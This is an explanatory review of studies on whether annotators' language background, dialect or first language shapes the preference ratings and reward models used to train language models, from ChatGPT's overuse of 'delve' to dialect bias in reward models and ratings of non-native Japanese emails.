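Researchers have measured how people and language models rate responses, emails and stories that differ in vocabulary, grammar or dialect. Wording can change a rating even when the content stays much the same. But none of these studies compared how annotators with different language backgrounds chose between the same responses. Most varied the texts and drew their raters from one language group, so it remains untested whether an annotator's first language or variety of English affects which response she prefers.

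### Did annotators' English give ChatGPT "delve"?

In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* why ChatGPT overuses "delve". AI companies had outsourced much of their response rating to workers in African countries, and such words might be more common in the English spoken there, for example in Nigeria. If so, the raters had rewarded wording that was normal to them, and the model had learned it.

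Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for evidence that the words ChatGPT overuses come from a particular variety of English. In biomedical abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. Twenty other word forms, including "intricate", "realm" and "underscores", had also spread without an obvious reason, and ChatGPT used them more than human authors did. Juzek and Ward counted all 21 in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts and speech from many countries, and found that none was especially common in any one variety.

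This counts only weakly against the regional explanation, because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. In the larger collections that Juzek and Ward checked, "delve" appeared between one and four times per million words. Even if Nigerians used it twice as often as other English speakers, the corpus might contain four Nigerian uses against two in another variety, a difference that could easily be chance.

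Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts that ChatGPT had written about the same paper, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. These raters showed no reliable preference (p = 0.17). When the abstract with the listed words had "delve" in its first sentence, about 58% of choices went to the other one. The researchers suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They had also forced ChatGPT to use particular words, which may have made those abstracts worse. They recorded participants' first languages and self-assessed English but analysed everyone together rather than comparing groups of raters.

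### The 2025 experiment

In their 2025 follow-up, Juzek and Ward chose the words differently. They gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model and had each write the rest. One was the base model, and the other, called Instruct, had also been trained on human preferences. They treated any word that Instruct used much more often than the base model as one that annotators might have rewarded. Instruct used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, for example, compared with 0.6 for the base model. Instruct had also received other training, such as practice in following instructions, but Juzek and Ward considered human feedback the most plausible cause of the differences.

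They gave each word a score equal to its percentage increase divided by 1,000, and added up the scores of all the words in a text. Llama Instruct then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. The researchers discarded versions that were too long or too short, or that contained any of the 21 words from their earlier study, so the experiment did not test "delve" itself. They chose 30 pairs from the rest with similar lengths but very different scores, averaging 7.2 for the higher-scoring version and 1.7 for the other.

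Each of the 400 participants, most in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, was to judge 20 of the pairs. The researchers dropped 187 people, most for missing hidden instructions to click a particular button, which left 4,039 choices. The remaining participants chose the word-heavy version 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test comparing this share with the 50% expected by chance gave p < 0.01.

That test treats every choice as independent, although the same people and the same 30 pairs recur throughout. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for this, and report a z value of 33.2 for the average share of 0.524. But that value tests whether the share differs from zero, when the question is whether it differs from one half. The reported figures imply a standard error of 0.524/33.2 ≈ 0.016, so the share lies

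(0.524 − 0.5)/0.016 = 1.5

standard errors above one half, for a p-value of about 0.13. The 95% range runs from roughly 49% to 56%. The experiment therefore suggests a slight preference for these words but does not establish one.

The scoring also adds some noise. Many of the words with the largest increases appeared only about once in the base model's text, so their percentages are unreliable, and the list includes accidental entries such as "radar" and "theanine". A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points to a text's score, more than the average total for a word-heavy version. Yet participants chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", and 54.5% of the time when it did not. Juzek and Ward noticed this difference only after collecting the data. They suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out as "delve" does.

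Typicality bias does not obviously explain a preference for these words, since the base model rarely used them. Juzek and Ward raise another possibility, that annotators skim unfamiliar text and take certain words as a sign of quality.

The experiment tests whether human feedback could favour these words, but it does not test the regional explanation, because all the participants came from the countries where companies are thought to recruit. If Americans also chose the word-heavy versions 52.4% of the time, the annotators' region would not matter. Juzek and Ward say further research is needed to separate the effects of location, dialect, age and the task itself. They have published the 30 pairs, so other researchers could show them to people in Britain or the United States. If that group had no preference, detecting the difference with 80% power would require about 6,800 independent choices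 from each group.

### Speakers of six dialects judging an assistant

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators liked a response less when it contained more of the everyday grammar of their own dialect. This is evidence against the regional explanation, which assumes that annotators reward the English they use themselves.

The researchers worked with linguists and other native speakers to list the spellings, words and grammatical features of nine national varieties of English. The researchers also asked these experts which grammatical features an AI assistant should use itself. Depending on the dialect, the experts rejected up to 90% of the features in a standard reference database, though people use many of them. In Irish English, for example, an assistant should understand "youse" as the plural of "you" but not say it.

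Language models then produced two versions of each response. Both had local spelling and vocabulary, such as "travellers" and "car parks" in the Australian versions. The "user" version also had the grammar of everyday speech, while the "assistant" version had only the features the experts had approved for an assistant. For each of six dialects, native speakers compared 100 pairs and chose the version that better represented how an assistant should respond. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the middle rating.

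| Dialect | Assistant version preferred | No clear preference | User version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Indian | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| Irish | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Nigerian | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Philippine | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Scottish | 74% | 22% | 4% |

On average, the raters preferred the assistant version in 81% of pairs and the user version in 4%. Familiarity evidently depends on the setting as well as the dialect. An Irish reader may hear "youse" every day but rarely see it in written advice, so it can look out of place. So a company can't predict which version an annotator will prefer from the way she talks to her friends.

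The instructions may have contributed to this result. In a companion comparison, Oh and colleagues told raters that users might write informal or nonstandard constructions but that the model generally should not. They describe the procedure behind this result as similar. If these raters received the same guidance, their choices partly reflect how well they followed it.

The user versions may also have overdone the dialect. One Australian response recommended roadside restaurants as "your most best bet for, like, authentic, home-cooked meals", which an Australian could reject as a poor imitation. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that adding more dialect features does not make text sound more authentic. The researchers trained models to produce Australian, Indian and Northern British English, using a reward for dialect features. The training method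 that optimised this reward most aggressively did not produce the responses that people judged most dialectal, although only two people judged each dialect.

In the DialectLLM comparison, each group of speakers judged responses in its own dialect, so the percentages for Ireland and India concern different pairs of texts. Both versions in each pair used the raters' own spelling and vocabulary, and there was no standard American version, so an Australian may still prefer "travellers" to "travelers". The study contradicts a general preference for one's own everyday speech, but not a preference for one's own standard written English.

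### Reward models and African American Language

A reward model learns to predict annotators' choices, so its scores might reveal a preference for one dialect even when nobody recorded who the annotators were. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on mainstream American English and on African American Language, a variety spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada.

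The study tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests from a standard test set, each with a better and a worse response. Two rule-based programs rewrote the requests and responses in African American Language, changing the grammar and then some spellings to reflect pronunciation. A model was correct if it gave the better response the higher score. All 17 were less accurate on the rewritten texts, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

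Some of the errors could matter to users. When the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal above a response that gave out a number. When the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the responses were also rewritten, it scored the response with the number higher.

Mire and colleagues then compared reward models' scores for the same response in mainstream English and African American Language. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But when the researchers repeated the test with 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no reliable difference.

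The rewriting programs may explain part of this conflict. In earlier checks, linguistics students who spoke African American Language rated one program's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One rewritten response contained "uploat" for "upload". A reward model that penalises misspellings would score such a text lower even without any particular bias against the dialect. The human-written texts were also a poor test, because they were mostly Twitter posts with no request to answer, unlike the material used to train reward models.

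The reward models also gave higher scores to mainstream responses when the request itself was in African American Language. Mire and colleagues see this as pushing the conversation towards mainstream English, but it is less clear whether users would object. The researchers cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the variety as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The raters in DialectLLM also did not want an assistant to copy their everyday grammar. As with accents in Spain, a variety's prestige may affect how its own speakers judge it. Lower accuracy is still a problem whatever users prefer, because the reward model is worse at telling a good response from a bad one.

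Mire and colleagues compared texts, not annotators, so they cannot say where the bias came from. Annotators may have disliked African American Language. Mire and colleagues also consider it plausible that the preference data contained too little of the dialect for the reward model to learn from. Or the base model may have picked up the bias from ordinary web text before annotation. Researchers could isolate the annotators' influence by training two reward models on the same responses, one using the choices of people who speak the dialect and the other using the choices of people who do not.

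### Japanese emails by native and non-native writers

Companies also use general-purpose language models to rate text in place of people. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) compares six such models with native Japanese readers. The study is the closest written equivalent to the accent experiments, because its native and non-native writers expressed the same content.

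Learners of Japanese whose first languages were English, Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish had written emails to ask for a recommendation letter, ask for more time or decline a request. Native writers had then rewritten them. After exclusions, 1,536 native speakers each read one email, with no information about its writer, and responded to nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Three statements concerned status (intelligent, competent, educated), three solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate) and three fluency (fluent, clear, precise).

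The readers rated the learners lower on all three. The table sets these gaps beside those of GPT-5.4, one of the six models.

| Scale | Learners' gap, Japanese readers | Learners' gap, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −1.11 | −0.95 |
| Status | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| Solidarity | −0.49 | About −0.22 |

The readers' gaps were 28%, 14% and 12% of the scale, much larger than the gaps of about 5% in truth ratings in the first Chicago experiment. This fits the earlier evidence that opinions of a person shift more easily than belief in a statement. Nobody in the Japanese study judged whether anything in the emails was true.

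Orita and colleagues argue that hard-to-read text lowers opinions of its writer, just as hard-to-follow speech lowers opinions of the speaker. Their results are compatible with this, but they did not measure how much effort the emails took to read. Errors are also evidence of how well someone writes, so a lower rating for clarity or precision may simply be accurate. Lower ratings for approachability and trustworthiness are harder to justify this way, although a learner may also have misjudged how polite to be. The same person rated all nine qualities, so a poor first impression could have lowered every score.

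All six models rated the learners' emails lower on all three scales, as the human raters did. The models' solidarity gaps were smaller than the human gap, with the largest at 0.38 points. Replacing human annotators with a language model would therefore reduce this penalty in some respects but not remove it.

The models' ratings also varied with the learner's first language in 17 of 18 tests, while the human ratings did not vary reliably. Orita and colleagues suggest that the models respond to finer details of the text. But each email had only four or five human ratings, from different people, so the human ratings were much noisier than a model's scores. The human readers may have made similar distinctions that the study was too imprecise to detect.

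The study varied the writers and kept the readers' background the same. Other learners of Japanese might judge these emails less harshly, because they make the same mistakes or don't notice them. They might also judge them more harshly, like the students in Prague who gave lower truth ratings to non-native speakers of English. The emails already come in matched pairs, so giving them to both groups of readers would test this directly. The results would still have little bearing on most AI training data, because language models seldom make learners' mistakes.

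### Do raters agree less in a second language?

Second-language annotators might judge wording less consistently, which would add noise to preference data even if they have no shared preference. The paired ratings of stories in *LLMs as Cultural Archives* suggest this. The two raters' fluency scores correlated at 0.9 for stories in Chinese, 0.8 in Indonesian and 0.9 in Arabic. For stories in English, the correlations between raters from the same countries were only 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0, respectively.

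Only six people took part, and both the stories and their range of quality differed between languages. The Egyptian raters' average fluency scores ranged from below 2 to above 5 out of 10 for Arabic stories, depending on the model and method, but were all between 8.5 and 9.1 for English stories.

An invented example shows how far such a narrow range could lower the correlation. Suppose each score is the story's true fluency plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7. The expected correlation between two raters is then

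variance of true fluency / (variance of true fluency + 0.7²).

If true fluency has a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation is 4/4.49, or 0.89, but with a standard deviation of 0.3 points it falls to 0.09/0.58, or 0.16. Equally careful raters could therefore produce both the high Arabic correlation and a very low English one. A fair test would need many more raters, including native English speakers, and English stories that vary as much in quality as the Arabic ones.

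### Preference data that records who the raters are

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) combines preference data with unusually detailed information about the raters. The 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations in English with 21 language models. In the first turn of each conversation, a participant saw up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked about English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence, but their list of basic questions does not include first language.

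The models' ranking varied with where participants came from. Compared with the overall ranking, one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the rankings also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people.

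Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. When the group included only American men, the model they chose tended to suit the American population less well than one chosen by a representative sample. Who the annotators are can therefore affect which model is chosen. But the simulation divided people by gender, ethnicity and age, not by language.

The regional differences are also weak evidence about language. Participants wrote their own requests, so people in different regions asked about different things, and a model may be better at some topics than others. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using a subset with equal numbers of conversations about values, controversies and unrestricted topics, but people still chose their own questions within each type. Values and politics also differ between regions, and the researchers deliberately encouraged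 controversial subjects, so someone in Nairobi and someone in Texas may disagree about a response on abortion for reasons unrelated to its English.

The researchers found clusters of nearly identical requests from very different people. In one, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within such clusters, but the participants had received different responses from different selections of models, so even these clusters do not show how two people would rate the same text.

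A proper comparison needs several people with known language backgrounds to judge the same responses. According to Kirk and colleagues, the DICES dataset provides demographic details for several raters of each conversation, which would suit this comparison if those details include language. HelpSteer3-Preference partly meets the requirement, since several annotators from an international pool judged each pair of responses. If Wang and colleagues could link each judgment to the annotator's first language, schooling and usual variety of English, they could check whether annotators from different backgrounds choose differently when the two responses are equally accurate.
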